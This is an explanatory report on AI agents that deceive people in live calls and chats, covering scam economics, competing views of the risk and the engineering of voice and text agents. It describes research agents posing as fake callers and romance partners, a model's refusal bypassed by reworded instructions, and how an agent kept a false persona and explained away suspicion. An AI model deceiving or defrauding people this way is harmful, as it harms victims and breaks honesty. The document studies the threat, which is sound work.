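# Real-time conversational deception by AI agents: what the evidence on interactive manipulation shows

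## What counts as live conversational deception

Conversational deception by AI agents means using software built on large language models (the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) to mislead a person through an exchange of messages or a phone call. Automated fraud is much older than these models, but the automated part used to rely on wording that someone had prepared in advance. A language model composes each reply in response to what the other person has just said. People disagree about how much this matters in practice, partly because they use the same terms for different things.

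In an invented example, a man phones a woman, says he works for a parcel company, and asks for her date of birth so that he can release a package. She tells him she hasn't ordered anything. He agrees that this is odd, checks again, and says the parcel seems to be a present, and that he has to ask because the sender paid for an identity check. He has used her objection, which should have ended the first story, to build a second one that explains why she hasn't ordered anything.

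In adaptive deception, the deceiver composes each message in response to what the target has just said. The target is the person the deceiver is trying to mislead, whether or not the attempt succeeds. Scripted deception follows wording or branches fixed before the conversation starts. For example, a recording that asks for the target's date of birth would keep asking for it regardless of the reply.

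*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) treats this ability to adjust as one of three reasons why generative AI brings a new kind of risk. The other two are that long conversations allow influence in steps too small to notice, and that no human reviews most exchanges between people and these systems.

### Persuasion, manipulation, deception

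The same paper, written mostly at Google DeepMind, supplies much of the vocabulary. Persuasion is the broad term for any attempt to change someone's beliefs or behaviour by communication, honest or not. Rational persuasion uses facts, evidence and sound argument. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways that weaken the target's own decision-making. Deception is manipulation that plants a false belief. Some manipulation involves no deception, since playing on a person's guilt or loneliness need not make them believe anything untrue.

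Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, keep this scheme but define deception as *deliberately* causing false beliefs. El-Sayed and colleagues also cite a definition that requires only systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. The difference could matter a lot for a chatbot that misleads people unprompted, because it is unclear what would count as a language model acting deliberately. It matters less for fraud and experiments on fraud, where a person has given the system its false identity and intends the deception.

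Real conversations mix these categories. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites good evidence for exercise and also shames the client about their body. A fraudster can say many accurate things about a target's bank to support one lie about who is calling. The paper also distinguishes persuasion from coercion, which relies on threats the person cannot realistically resist. A caller who poses as a police officer and threatens arrest is hard to classify, because the threat is coercive only while the target believes the lie.

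Security professionals call the criminal version *social engineering*, which means getting information, access or money by deceiving people instead of breaking into machines. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, lists several definitions of the term. The narrowest covers only tricking someone into revealing information such as a password, while the broadest includes fraud committed by winning a person's trust. The broadest is the most useful here because many of the worst cases end in a bank transfer and involve no password.

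A pretext is the false identity and reason for contact that a social engineer presents. MITRE's *CAPEC-407*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack methods, describes it as an invented scenario with an assumed role, and warns that a target who notices holes in it will probably detect the deception. In the parcel call, the man kept the identity he had given and repaired his stated reason for calling. Vishing, short for voice phishing, is defined in *Avoiding Social Engineering and Phishing Attacks*, from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, as social engineering by voice.

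### From the recorded call to the autonomous agent

Between a recording and a fully adaptive machine there are several intermediate forms. What separates them is who or what produces the next line.

| Form | What produces the next line | What an unexpected objection changes |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded robocall | A recording | Nothing |
| Branching menu | A program choosing among fixed branches | Nothing, unless someone prepared a branch for it |
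| Human with a playbook | A person working from prepared dialogue | The person finds the nearest prepared answer, or improvises |
| Human with AI-suggested replies | A model drafts, a person decides what to send | The model drafts a new answer, which the person may use, edit or drop |
| Autonomous agent | A model, with nobody in between | The model composes a new answer and the system sends it |

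The simplest case is a call that plays a recorded message instead of connecting to a live person, which the FTC (the US consumer protection agency) calls a robocall. More interactive systems take some input. Krebs on Security (2021), a news site on cybercrime, described OTP Agency, a service whose automated calls warned people of suspicious activity on their account and asked them to key in a one-time passcode, which then appeared on the fraudster's screen. The service didn't need to understand language because it only had to collect a number. According to 5KBW, the chambers of the barrister who prosecuted its operators, logs indicated that more than 3,000 fraudsters used it to make over 66,000 calls between March and October 2021. Computer Weekly reported that the more expensive subscription included call scripts written by the defendants themselves. Scripted deception can therefore already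 reach many people cheaply, and any claim about what AI adds has to be compared with that baseline.

A live human on the line doesn't guarantee adaptation either. The FTC (2018) addressed "soundboard" calls, in which an operator listens and plays recorded clips instead of speaking. People complained that they weren't getting appropriate responses to their questions, and the agency learned that operators were often handling several calls at once. Its staff decided to treat these calls as robocalls. The calls are interactive because an operator hears the target and chooses each response, but the operator can choose only from the recorded clips.

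Human fraudsters with playbooks are harder to place in the table. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 145 insiders from compounds, mostly in Southeast Asia, that run romance baiting scams. In these scams, the fraudster builds affection over weeks of messages and then steers the target into a fake investment. Most of the insiders were trafficked workers. One recalled that the bosses supplied scripted dialogues to copy and paste, but also trained workers extensively to offer the target "emotional value", so the work evidently mixed recitation with improvisation. By late 2024, operators were also pasting victims' messages into ChatGPT to get draft replies that fitted the conversation, which puts these operators on the fourth row of the table.

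*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example of the fifth row, a research system called ViKing built from commercial services. ViKing places a phone call and then holds the conversation without a human operator. It transcribes what the person says, has a language model write a reply, speaks the reply in a synthetic voice, and repeats the cycle until one side ends the call.

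### Why assistance and autonomy need separate evidence

The fourth and fifth rows can look identical to the target, and writers often don't distinguish between them. *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of privacy risks, describes within a few paragraphs both a model that suggests follow-up messages to an attacker when a target hesitates and a model that sustains the real-time conversation itself. El-Sayed and colleagues also cover both AI that acts on people directly and AI text that one human uses on another. Grouping the two seems reasonable in a catalogue of harms, but it makes it harder to judge what AI agents can do.

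A person who reads each draft before sending it throws out replies that contradict yesterday's story or sound like a customer service bot, so the target never sees them. If the fraud succeeds, the person and the model both contributed, and the outcome doesn't show how the model would have done alone. An operator with good drafting software may handle more conversations than before, but the number still depends on that operator's attention, and somebody has to house, pay or coerce them. The argument that AI will make skilled deception almost free therefore depends on removing the operator.

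Counting cases has the same problem. Gressel and colleagues asked 34 insiders about AI from late 2024 onwards, and all 34 reported using ChatGPT daily, mainly to polish tone, translate and draft replies. The researchers had received no reports of AI agents running the whole trust-building stage or an entire scam. A headline saying that every scam compound in the sample uses AI to deceive people would be accurate, but most readers would take it to mean that AI agents run the scams, which the interviews don't support.

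### How to read the results

Most experiments in this area report compliance, the share of targets who did what the deceiver asked or said they would do it. The act that counts as compliance varies a lot between experiments. Participants in the ViKing experiment played employees of a fictitious company and could give away its invented secrets, while those in a separate trial by Gressel and colleagues were asked to install a harmless app on their phones. Neither act is the same as sending one's savings to a stranger, and the two compliance rates aren't directly comparable.

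Each figure also needs a comparison, such as a human baseline, the result that people get on the same task. The usefulness of that baseline depends on how skilled those people are. The human partners in the trial by Gressel and colleagues had six hours of training, and the researchers note that they lacked the months of experience and the desperation of real scam workers. An AI that outperforms them has therefore been shown to outperform only briefly trained amateurs. The AI and human partners also recommended different apps under different pretexts, so the app could explain part of any gap. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to state how many people took the human test and how its conditions differed from the AI's. Both details are worth reporting in deception studies too.

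A control group addresses a different question, namely what would have happened without the conversation. In the DeepMind manipulation study, control participants read static information cards instead of talking to the model. The cards were also slanted towards one option, so the comparison isolates what a conversation adds to one-sided reading. Other comparisons can be informative without addressing either question. The ViKing experiment split its participants into four groups by how much warning they received about phone fraud, which is a good way to study warnings but doesn't show how a human caller would have done.

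Then there is the arithmetic. Suppose (these numbers are invented) that 30 of 100 people comply with an AI caller and 20 of 100 comply with a human one. There are three common ways to report the gap:

- The difference is 10 percentage points.
- The probability ratio, which medical researchers call the risk ratio, is 30% divided by 20%, or 1.5. People were one and a half times as likely to comply with the AI.
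- The odds ratio is about 1.7. Odds divide those who complied by those who didn't, giving 30/70 (about 0.43) for the AI and 20/80 (0.25) for the human, and 0.43 divided by 0.25 is roughly 1.7.

All of these are correct, but "1.7 times as likely" would be wrong. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, warns that reading an odds ratio as a probability ratio overstates the effect, especially when more than about 20% of people experience the event. Compliance rates in deception experiments are often well above that. If 3% of one group and 2% of another comply, the probability ratio is 1.5 and the odds ratio is 1.52, so the mistake hardly matters. If the rates are 75% and 50%, the probability ratio is still 1.5 but the odds ratio is 3. *Relative Measures of Association for Binary Outcomes*, a guide for health researchers, describes a trial of subsidised malaria tests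 in which the odds ratio was 2.7 and the probability ratio only 1.45. It notes that journalists and other readers tend to confuse the two even when a paper is worded carefully.

An odds ratio can be turned back into a probability by anyone who knows the comparison group's rate. If that rate is $p_0$ and the odds ratio is $OR$, the other group's rate is

$$p_1 = \frac{OR \cdot p_0}{1 - p_0 + OR \cdot p_0}$$

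An odds ratio of 1.7 raises a 2% rate to about 3.4%, and a 50% rate to about 63%. Without the starting rate, a reader can't tell a gain of one percentage point from a gain of thirteen. Group size also matters. With 20 people in each group, 30% against 20% is six people against four, and one person changing their mind would halve the gap.

### Can it, will it, is it happening

A statement like "AI can now run phone scams" may be a claim about ability, willingness or actual use, and each needs its own evidence.

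Ability is the easiest to test, at least roughly. Researchers build an agent, have it talk with study volunteers, and see what the volunteers do. Some tests use a second language model to play the victim, but then the result depends on how closely that model behaves like a person. Researchers can't ethically use real victims or cause real losses, and Figueiredo and colleagues say their results "cannot be directly extrapolated to the real world". Stronger models have since replaced the ones in these experiments, so current agents can probably still do what the tested agents did, and a failure in 2024 is weak evidence that an agent would fail today.

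Willingness is whether a model will deceive when someone asks it to, or when deceiving would help with a task it has been given. In the first pilot of ViKing, the researchers told the language model outright to trick people, and it refused to produce anything usable. It took part after they changed the instructions. The refusal was therefore no evidence that the model lacked the skill, though other models might still refuse. Two related measures are propensity, how often a model uses manipulative tactics under given instructions, and efficacy, how much the conversation changes people's beliefs or actions compared with a control group. Akbulut and colleagues found that propensity did not consistently predict efficacy, so a model that manipulates often may still do it badly.

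Evidence that criminals are using AI agents to deceive people in live conversation has to come from case records, interviews and seized equipment. An experiment can show that a tool works, but criminals may still not use it if something else is cheaper. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that cost was the main barrier to full automation, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for access to the models. Those interviews ended in 2025, and the researchers expected the price of access to keep falling.

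## Three views of the danger and the questions that divide them

Researchers who agree that AI agents can hold a deceptive conversation still disagree about where the danger lies. Those who take the skill view think agents already equal or beat people at winning trust and changing minds. Those who take the cost view think the main change is that skilled conversation has become cheap, so agents don't need to outperform people to be dangerous. Sceptics think nobody has yet established either claim outside an experiment. Few people hold any of these views in pure form, and some of the best support for the sceptics comes from researchers who are themselves alarmed.

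### The skill view

Gressel and colleagues study the version of the danger closest to actual fraud. They divide romance baiting into three stages: finding targets, building trust over weeks or months, and taking the money. Because the theft depends on trust, they asked whether an AI agent could win more of it than a human operator. The agent did so in their week-long trial, where 46% of participants installed the app it recommended, compared with 18% for the human partners.

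They think this matters for real scams for two reasons. First, most of the work is conversation. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on finding targets and building trust. Second, the conversation looks harmless. An operator in the trust-building stage asks about the target's day, remembers the answer and offers sympathy, and developers train chatbots to do much the same. A model therefore needs no special talent for lying beyond keeping up a false identity, and a safety filter has little to flag. Gressel and colleagues conclude that these scams "may be amenable to full-scale LLM automation", which is a claim about what syndicates could do.

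The best evidence on persuasion in general is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, compared leading models with members of the public, winners of a persuasion tournament, champion debaters and professional fundraisers. The models were more persuasive than every group. This advantage is new, or at least newly discovered. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies of older models and found no overall difference between AI and human persuaders.

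These two bodies of work support the skill view in different ways. Gressel and colleagues think that models win trust by seeming attentive and understanding. Hackenburg and colleagues trace most of their models' advantage to the amount of information in each reply. When they held an AI to human message lengths and writing speeds, it only tied with champion debaters who had received extra coaching. An agent posing as a lonely divorcee would lose that advantage too, because it couldn't answer every text instantly with 300 words of facts. Most fraudsters still couldn't match those debaters, but a result about policy arguments may not apply to emotional trust.

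### The cost view

Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026) take the cost view in *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*. They place the main risk of today's AI phone fraud in "the economics of automation" and not in new or superhuman techniques, although they don't rule those out for future systems. Their argument starts from the limits of human callers, who need training and can hold only one conversation at a time. On this view, an AI caller that is only about as good as a person is already dangerous, and in their survey, listeners rated the best synthetic voices about as highly as human ones.

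It can even be enough to be much worse than a person. Suppose a fraudster holds $n$ conversations, each of which costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, and keeps an average of $G$ from each success. Then

$$\text{expected profit} = n\,(pG - c)$$

In an invented example, a successful call brings in £400. A human caller costs £4 a call and succeeds once in 50 calls, for an average profit of £4 a call. An AI caller costs 20p a call and succeeds only once in 500 calls, for an average profit of 60p. But the fraudster can run a thousand copies at once, which together make £600 in the time the human takes to make £4. The break-even success rate is the cost of a call divided by the gain from a successful one, $c/G$, which is one in 100 for the human and one in 2,000 for the AI. Cheaper calls therefore make it worthwhile to phone people no human fraudster would have bothered to call.

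The cost argument predates convincing AI phone calls. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), a study of personalised phishing messages, estimated a gain in profitability of up to 50 times. But *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, a summary of the 2026 study, describes live calls as roughly break-even, with some voice models earning a few dollars an hour and others losing money. The cost view is therefore partly a forecast that prices will keep falling and quality will keep rising. That forecast seems fairly likely to hold, but it doesn't show that automated calls make good money now.

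### The sceptical view

The fullest sceptical argument concerns elections. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Simon and Altay (2025) argue that generative AI did not upend the elections of 2023 and 2024, when nearly half of the world's population had a chance to vote. Commentators had predicted that it would, but Simon and Altay argue that older influences, such as politicians' own willingness to lie, mattered far more.

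They argue that misinformation has to be made, reach voters and hold their attention, and then change their minds. AI makes the first step easier, but it was already easy, since a photograph taken out of context or a plain lie is often enough. The main bottleneck is attention, because voters already receive more messages during a campaign than they can take in. Personalised messages face the same limit, since AI makes them easier to write but not easier to get in front of people.

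The last step is also hard. Simon and Altay point out that the 2024 US election cycle cost more than $15 billion, and that campaigns get remarkably little for such sums. They cite an analysis of 40 field experiments, which estimated that campaign contact and advertising have an average effect of zero on voters' choice of candidate in US general elections. In another experiment, 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effect. People check new claims against what they already believe, consider who is making them, and avoid sources they distrust. Simon and Altay see no good reason why people would treat AI differently.

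They also consider the objection that people may grow close to AI companions and trust them as friends. They reply that even long-term romantic partners rarely seem to argue each other into new political views, so a chatbot is unlikely to do better. They accept that conversations with AI have changed people's minds in experiments, including about conspiracy theories, but note that researchers paid the participants to have those conversations. They also suspect that AI persuades best when the evidence supports its claims. In a later opinion piece, *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon repeats the point about payment but acknowledges that some of the most persuasive models in one large study were among the least accurate.

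A field experiment has since supported the argument about attention. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) found that a chatbot that worked political arguments into everyday use for eight weeks moved opinions about a tenth as much as one openly persuasive conversation. The chatbot seldom had a natural opening, and four in ten users never encountered the topic.

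The argument from small average effects applies poorly to fraud. A campaign needs to shift many people slightly, whereas a fraudster can succeed by strongly influencing a few. A scam that took the savings of one person in a thousand would have a very small average effect but could be very profitable. Targets also rarely have firm prior opinions about a scammer's claims, such as whether a parcel is waiting for them. And while people may not adopt a partner's politics, they do lend partners money, which is closer to what romance baiting exploits.

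The point about attention applies better to fraud, since a stranger still has to get someone to answer the phone or reply to a message. Once someone responds, though, a fraudster can choose the subject, which the chatbot in the field experiment could not. The point about paid participants may apply more strongly to fraud than to politics, because a request for money gives people a reason to be suspicious that a political argument doesn't.

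Sceptics about fraud object that the trials use mild stand-ins for harm, such as installing a harmless app. Participants in the phone study by Heiding and colleagues judged recordings or transcripts rather than taking live calls. Sceptics also object that the human competitors are weak, as with the briefly trained partners in the romance-baiting trial. This second objection has less force against the persuasion experiments, whose organisers sought out strong opponents and offered them prizes of up to £1,000.

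A further objection is that criminals still rely on people, especially when it is time to take the money. In the compounds that Gressel and colleagues studied, workers who have won a target's trust must pass the target to senior staff, who take the money. Witts (2026), in *Research reveals how criminal gangs are using AI to improve financial scams*, reports a talk at the Black Hat security conference in which Eric Huber, an investigator at TD Bank, demonstrated software made for such operations and said that it helps "some poor person do the scamming". Huber still takes the overall threat seriously, and American Banker's *$300 AI tool kits let criminals bypass bank security* quotes him as saying, "It's not hype. It's real." The handover is also only limited reassurance, because agents that built the trust and left a person only to take the money would still replace most of the human labour.

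Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. They found little evidence that generative AI had lowered the skill needed to enter cybercrime or disrupted its business models. Its effects were mostly in work that criminals had already automated heavily, such as social media bots, and in some romance scams. They call this an intensification of existing patterns "rather than a rupture". But they chose to leave out serious organised crime groups, so their findings provide little evidence about the syndicates that run scam compounds.

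### Where the views fit together

Much of the disagreement is about emphasis. In the profit formula, the skill view is about $p$ and the cost view is mainly about $c$ and $n$, so both could easily be true. Hackenburg and colleagues make the cost argument themselves when they warn that persuasive AI could help scammers overcome their long-standing shortage of human workers. They also accept that for mass persuasion, reach may matter more than how persuasive each message is, which is close to what Simon and Altay say.

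The field experiment by Velez and colleagues found a large effect from an open conversation and a tiny one from the covert campaign. These results show how the skill view and the sceptical view can both be right. A model can be very persuasive once a conversation is under way but still have little influence if such conversations are rare.

The cost view and the evidence from scam compounds also conflict less than they seem to, because they involve different workers. Heiding and colleagues compare AI with human callers paid US wages, whose calls would lose money. The syndicates use coerced labour, which insiders described as still cheaper than access to the models. AI could therefore become cheaper than callers in the US well before it becomes cheaper than coerced workers in places like Myanmar.

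The best response still depends on which view is right. If agents are dangerous mostly because they make deception cheap, slightly raising the cost of each call or account would help, because the profit per conversation is small. If agents are also much better than people at winning trust, the profit per conversation could be large, and a small extra cost would deter nobody.

### The questions on which they part

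Seven questions separate the views, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

1. **Can an agent keep a deception going as the other person responds?** A fraudulent phone call may require only a few minutes of consistency, while romance baiting requires weeks of it. An agent could be good enough for the first and hopeless at the second.

2. **Can it match professionals?** Beating amateurs would support the cost view but not the stronger forms of the skill view. Researchers can hardly recruit working fraudsters, so the nearest available opponents are penetration testers, whom organisations pay to attack them and report the weaknesses.

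3. **Do targets comply?** Even if they do in a trial, compliance could fall steeply as the stakes rise. It would have to fall much further for an AI than for a human to reverse the ranking between them, but a fall of the same size for both could still make the fraud unprofitable.

4. **Does persuasive skill carry over to deceit?** Someone arguing for a policy can use true facts and needs no false name. A fraudster has a pretext to protect, and every extra claim gives the target another thing to check. Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, which is a bad sign. Still, a false statistic about public spending is probably easier to get away with than a false employer.

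5. **Do people notice the machine, and does noticing protect them?** Holders of the skill view tend to assume that a successful agent passes for human. It may not have to. In the survey by Heiding and colleagues, listeners who found a caller persuasive were more likely to comply whether or not they believed the voice was human.

6. **Does it pay criminals to use agents?** This is where the cost view is most exposed, since it predicts that fraudsters will switch once agents become cheaper than the people they now use. If prices fall a long way and the syndicates still prefer human operators, then something other than cost is holding them back, and the likeliest candidate is that the agents aren't good enough.

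7. **Could current tests tell?** No ethical trial can supply the proof of real losses that a determined sceptic would want. Simulated targets avoid the ethical problem, but *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), a study of AI literacy training, suggests that at least one such test may overestimate how easily people give in. Criminal records have a different weakness. A victim may never learn whether a person or a program wrote the messages, so criminals could be using autonomous agents for some time before any case file shows it.

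## Can an agent keep a deception going as the other person responds?

An agent can keep a deception going for a few minutes on the phone or a week of text messages, and the remaining difficulties come largely from timing and memory. On the phone, it has to answer within a second or two and cope with people who hesitate, spell things out and talk over it. Over text, it can take its time, but it has to keep its persona consistent from day to day.

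### One turn of a phone call

Suppose that software replaces the man in the parcel call, and the woman has just said that she hasn't ordered anything. ViKing, the calling system that Figueiredo and colleagues built, would produce the next line in five steps:

1. A telephone service passes her voice to the system as a stream of audio.
2. Speech recognition software turns the audio into text and detects that she has stopped talking.
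3. A controlling program adds her words to the transcript of the call and sends the transcript to a language model. It also sends a fixed briefing, which contains her name and describes the caller's false identity, manner and purpose.
4. The model writes a reply.
5. Speech synthesis software turns the reply into a voice, starting on the first words while the model is still writing the rest, and the telephone service plays it to her.

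The language model stores nothing between turns, so the program keeps it in character by resending the briefing and the transcript each time. The model also decides when to hang up, either because the target has given the information or because she clearly isn't going to. The researchers wrote only about 1,000 lines of code for ViKing because they rented the main parts from companies such as Google and OpenAI.

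### Two seconds of silence

*Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of ten languages in which the most common gap between speakers was 0 to 200 milliseconds. A gap that short implies people plan their reply while the other person is still talking. A cascade does very little of this because it has to wait for the other person to finish.

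Popoca Moran and colleagues work for a freight technology company, and their agents haggled over haulage rates and posed as nobody. The chain is the same, though, and they measured it from the right place. A program played recorded lines to each agent and timed the silence that a caller would hear, whereas the frameworks' own figures leave out the time the sound spends travelling. One agent was a cascade built with LiveKit, an open-source framework. When it didn't need to look anything up, its median delay was 2,110 milliseconds, which breaks down roughly like this:

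| Stage | Milliseconds |
|---|---|
| The caller's voice travels to the agent | 423 |
| The system decides that the caller has finished | 578 |
| The language model starts its reply | 491 |
| Speech synthesis produces the first sound (remainder) | about 404 |
| The agent's voice travels back | 214 |
| **Silence the caller hears** | **2,110** |

Medians of separate stages don't add up exactly, so the figure for speech synthesis is what remains after subtracting the other rows from the total. Speech recognition has no row because it runs during the wait for the caller to finish. The model took 680 milliseconds to start its reply, but 189 of those overlapped with that wait.

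The total is more than ten times the upper end of the usual human gap. A real call would be even slower, because the test left out the telephone network, and looking something up added about 1.1 seconds more.

The time it takes to decide whether someone has finished speaking is the hardest of these delays to shorten. Uberti and Malkani (2026) explain in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, an OpenAI engineering account, that a system cuts people off if it guesses too soon and feels sluggish if it guesses too late. In 31% of its responses, the LiveKit agent failed to recognise that the caller had finished and waited 2.5 seconds before going ahead.

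ViKing had the opposite problem. Its delay averaged 2.1 seconds or less in three-quarters of calls, partly because it treated fairly short gaps as the end of a turn, which meant it sometimes talked over people. One participant complained that it spoke at every pause, even while they were looking for information. This is a problem for a system designed to call people and ask for things they have to look up.

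It isn't clear how much a two-second silence harms a deception. Three-quarters of ViKing's participants noticed delays, though some only rarely. Popoca Moran and colleagues cite research on virtual agents in which delays spoiled the experience only when they exceeded four seconds, and fillers such as "one second" made the wait feel shorter. Those users weren't trying to judge whether a caller was lying, so the threshold could be lower for someone who is suspicious of a caller. But people in call centres do pause while they type, so a caller who claims to be looking at a delivery record has a plausible explanation for being slow.

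### Listening while speaking

ViKing stops listening while it speaks, so it wouldn't hear someone interrupt with "hang on, who is this?" In about half of the calls, its replies averaged more than 15 seconds. People don't normally take turns this strictly. *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering* (2026) cites earlier findings that speakers overlap in over 40% of conversational turns.

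Overlapping speech is difficult for an agent to handle because different kinds call for opposite responses. According to *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026), an agent should respond when someone interrupts, but keep talking when the listener only says "mm-hm" to show attention (a backchannel). The agent also has to ignore remarks the person makes to somebody else in the room.

In tests by Popoca Moran and colleagues, two newer cascades, the LiveKit agent and one built with a framework called Pipecat, stopped for nearly every genuine interruption. They also stopped for nearly every backchannel (47 out of 50) and often treated it as an answer. In one call, the recorded voice said "ok" when the Pipecat agent had only begun to raise its offer, and the agent registered a deal and hung up.

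The log of that call contained the agent's whole offer, including a final question asking whether the other side agreed, but the other side had heard only the first few words. This mismatch could expose a deceptive agent, because it would rely on explanations the target never heard, and she would notice that its story didn't follow. The researchers used default settings, and both frameworks offer ways to handle backchannels better, so a careful builder might avoid the worst of these failures.

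Full-duplex speech models listen and speak at the same time. *Decoupling Conversational Dynamics in Full-Duplex Spoken Models through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that "full-duplex" describes what a system can do, not how it is built. Some designs add a separate controller that determines when a language model may speak, while others use one model trained to handle both the words and the timing. Engineers can start with a text model such as Llama, but it doesn't track the passage of time, so they have to add a way to synchronize it with a clock.

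OpenAI's version, GPT-Live, decides many times a second whether to speak, keep listening, pause or interrupt, and it can pass a hard question to a second model while it keeps talking, according to the company's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). OpenAI opened it to outside developers in September 2026, with support for telephone calls (*Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*, 2026).

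Popoca Moran and colleagues ran GPT-Live through the same tests as the two cascades. Across all replies, including those that required a lookup, its median delay was 2,445 milliseconds, against 2,616 for Pipecat and 3,090 for LiveKit. The difference from Pipecat could be due to chance. OpenAI advertises a delay of 0.8 seconds, which is about how long the model took to begin answering by its own timestamps. The network and OpenAI's own service added nearly 1.4 seconds. Although GPT-Live can listen and speak at once, it was still far slower than a person.

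GPT-Live was better at listening than the cascades. After stopping for a backchannel, such as "mm-hm", it resumed its sentence where it had left off in 10 of 19 cases, compared with 10 of 47 for the cascades. It mistook a backchannel for an answer once, while the cascades did so 15 times. These counts are only a rough guide because they come from 15 calls per system.

GPT-Live also misheard about 3% of the sums of money in the calls, while each cascade misheard about 13%. This could matter more to a fraudster than the delay does, because fraudsters often want a number or a password from a phone call. When participants spelled something out, ViKing often interrupted and took half of the answer as the whole, and calls asking for a password failed more often when this happened. The older passcode-stealing services didn't have this problem because their targets typed the digits on a keypad.

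The most ambitious attempt at natural timing is probably Dessa, a voice model that the payments company Block presented on its web page *Dessa* in October 2026. The model learned to talk from recorded human conversation alone, without any text. In Block's clips, it laughs mid-sentence and supplies a film title that someone has forgotten. It runs on a high-end laptop, so the conversation would not have to pass through a distant server. *Block's Dessa AI voice model learned to talk without text* (The News International, 2026) reports that it is a research preview, and the evidence for its fluency is a set of recordings that Block published itself.

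Natural timing isn't enough for fraud, however, because the software must also keep to an assigned name and goal. Block says that nobody steers Dessa in these clips and that it chooses its own words, voice and personality. Language models that take written instructions already keep to a name and goal fairly well, and GPT-Live lets developers set its tone, pace and style this way. NVIDIA's *Real-time Speech to Speech full duplex model for conversational AI* describes a full-duplex model that anyone can download, and the company says the model can use other software while it talks. If these models perform as their makers claim, software that both speaks with natural timing and follows instructions will soon be available, including on machines that no AI company can monitor.

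### Making up an answer

Figueiredo and colleagues found that ViKing usually replied plausibly to unexpected questions. When participants asked for the caller's full name, email address or phone number, ViKing made one up on the spot.

Invention can also ruin a pretext. In one call, the system posed as a business partner of the company's chief executive, and the participant asked whether it knew the executive's name. The system made up a name and claimed that the two had met several times. The participant, who had the company's staff details on screen, ended the call. The improvised explanation in the parcel example is much safer because the woman can't check whether somebody sent her a present. An agent that improvises fluently but can't tell which details the target can check will sometimes invent one that exposes the deception, as human liars also do.

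Some of ViKing's other mistakes were less human. It introduced itself as Erika to a participant called Erika. It asked another participant for their own phone number instead of the chief executive's. In a few calls, it read out placeholder text in place of the chief executive's name. Such errors were rare, even though ViKing ran on a version of GPT-4 from late 2023.

The conversations were also short. Deceptive calls lasted 92 seconds on average when the participant gave up the information and about 127 seconds when they didn't. Figueiredo and colleagues suggest that longer conversations give people more chances to see through the deception. But the difference could easily arise without anyone growing more suspicious over time, because the system hung up once it had the information, and a participant who kept stalling would make a call longer. The experiment shows that an agent can maintain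 a false identity for a minute or two, but it can't show much about whether one could do so for an hour.

### Being the same person for a week

Romance baiting takes weeks, and a chatbot is badly suited to it without extra software. It replies instantly in long, tidy paragraphs, never messages first, and doesn't keep track of the date. Gressel and colleagues therefore built their agent out of several parts, each of which makes up for something a chatbot lacks.

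The first is a stable persona. Participants talked to either a 31-year-old freelance software engineer from Mumbai or a 33-year-old social media consultant from Delhi, each with a family, hobbies and past relationships. The persona wrote short, informal messages, showed a lot of interest in the participant's life, and revealed more about itself gradually.

Memory takes more work in a week-long chat than in a phone call, because the chat is too long to send to the model in full every time. Each morning, a maintenance component assembled a new briefing from the backstory, the goals, the day's agenda, a summary of each previous day and the last 20 messages. New messages went onto the end of the briefing during the day. The agent therefore had recent messages in full but only summaries of earlier ones.

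A dialogue component wrote the replies and decided whether to react with an emoji. Another component rewrote the replies as casual texts and delayed some by minutes. The agent also followed a daily routine and went offline at night, though it would still answer a participant who wrote late.

The last part let the agent restart a conversation. After a long silence, a second language model judged whether the participant seemed open to more conversation or had already said goodnight. If the conversation seemed unfinished, the agent sent a light message. Judging when to leave someone alone matters almost as much as writing first, because hourly messages from a new friend soon become tiresome.

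Gressel and colleagues had to build all this themselves, but companies now sell some of it. Uberti and Malkani describe how GPT-Live condenses the record of a long call in the background while the original model keeps talking, so that the call can continue past the model's normal limit. Sesame, a company that designs voice companions around conversational timing, has given each of its four characters a separate memory. That memory covers both speech and text, according to ChatAI's *Sesame Launches Voice-First AI Agents With Memory, Search, and Personality*. These are legitimate products, but they suggest that lasting memory will be less of an obstacle to deception than it was in 2024.

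### Mistakes and excuses

The week-long agent still made glaring mistakes. It forgot a participant's name and introduced itself to someone it had already talked to. Gressel and colleagues don't say what caused these lapses, but a daily summary that left out a name would produce this kind of error. The mistakes did surprisingly little harm. The agent apologised for being forgetful, and participants readily accepted the excuse.

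A few participants did wonder whether they were talking to an AI, usually because their partner seemed to know so much. Instant replies might well have made them suspicious too, but the agent had built-in delays. One participant grew suspicious because the answers were so kind and caring, and asked whether the partner was using AI to write them. Like the caller with the parcel, the agent used the objection to add to its story, replying that it was typing in between work projects. The participant believed this, and by the end was convinced that the partner was a real programmer who worked from home and missed his parents.

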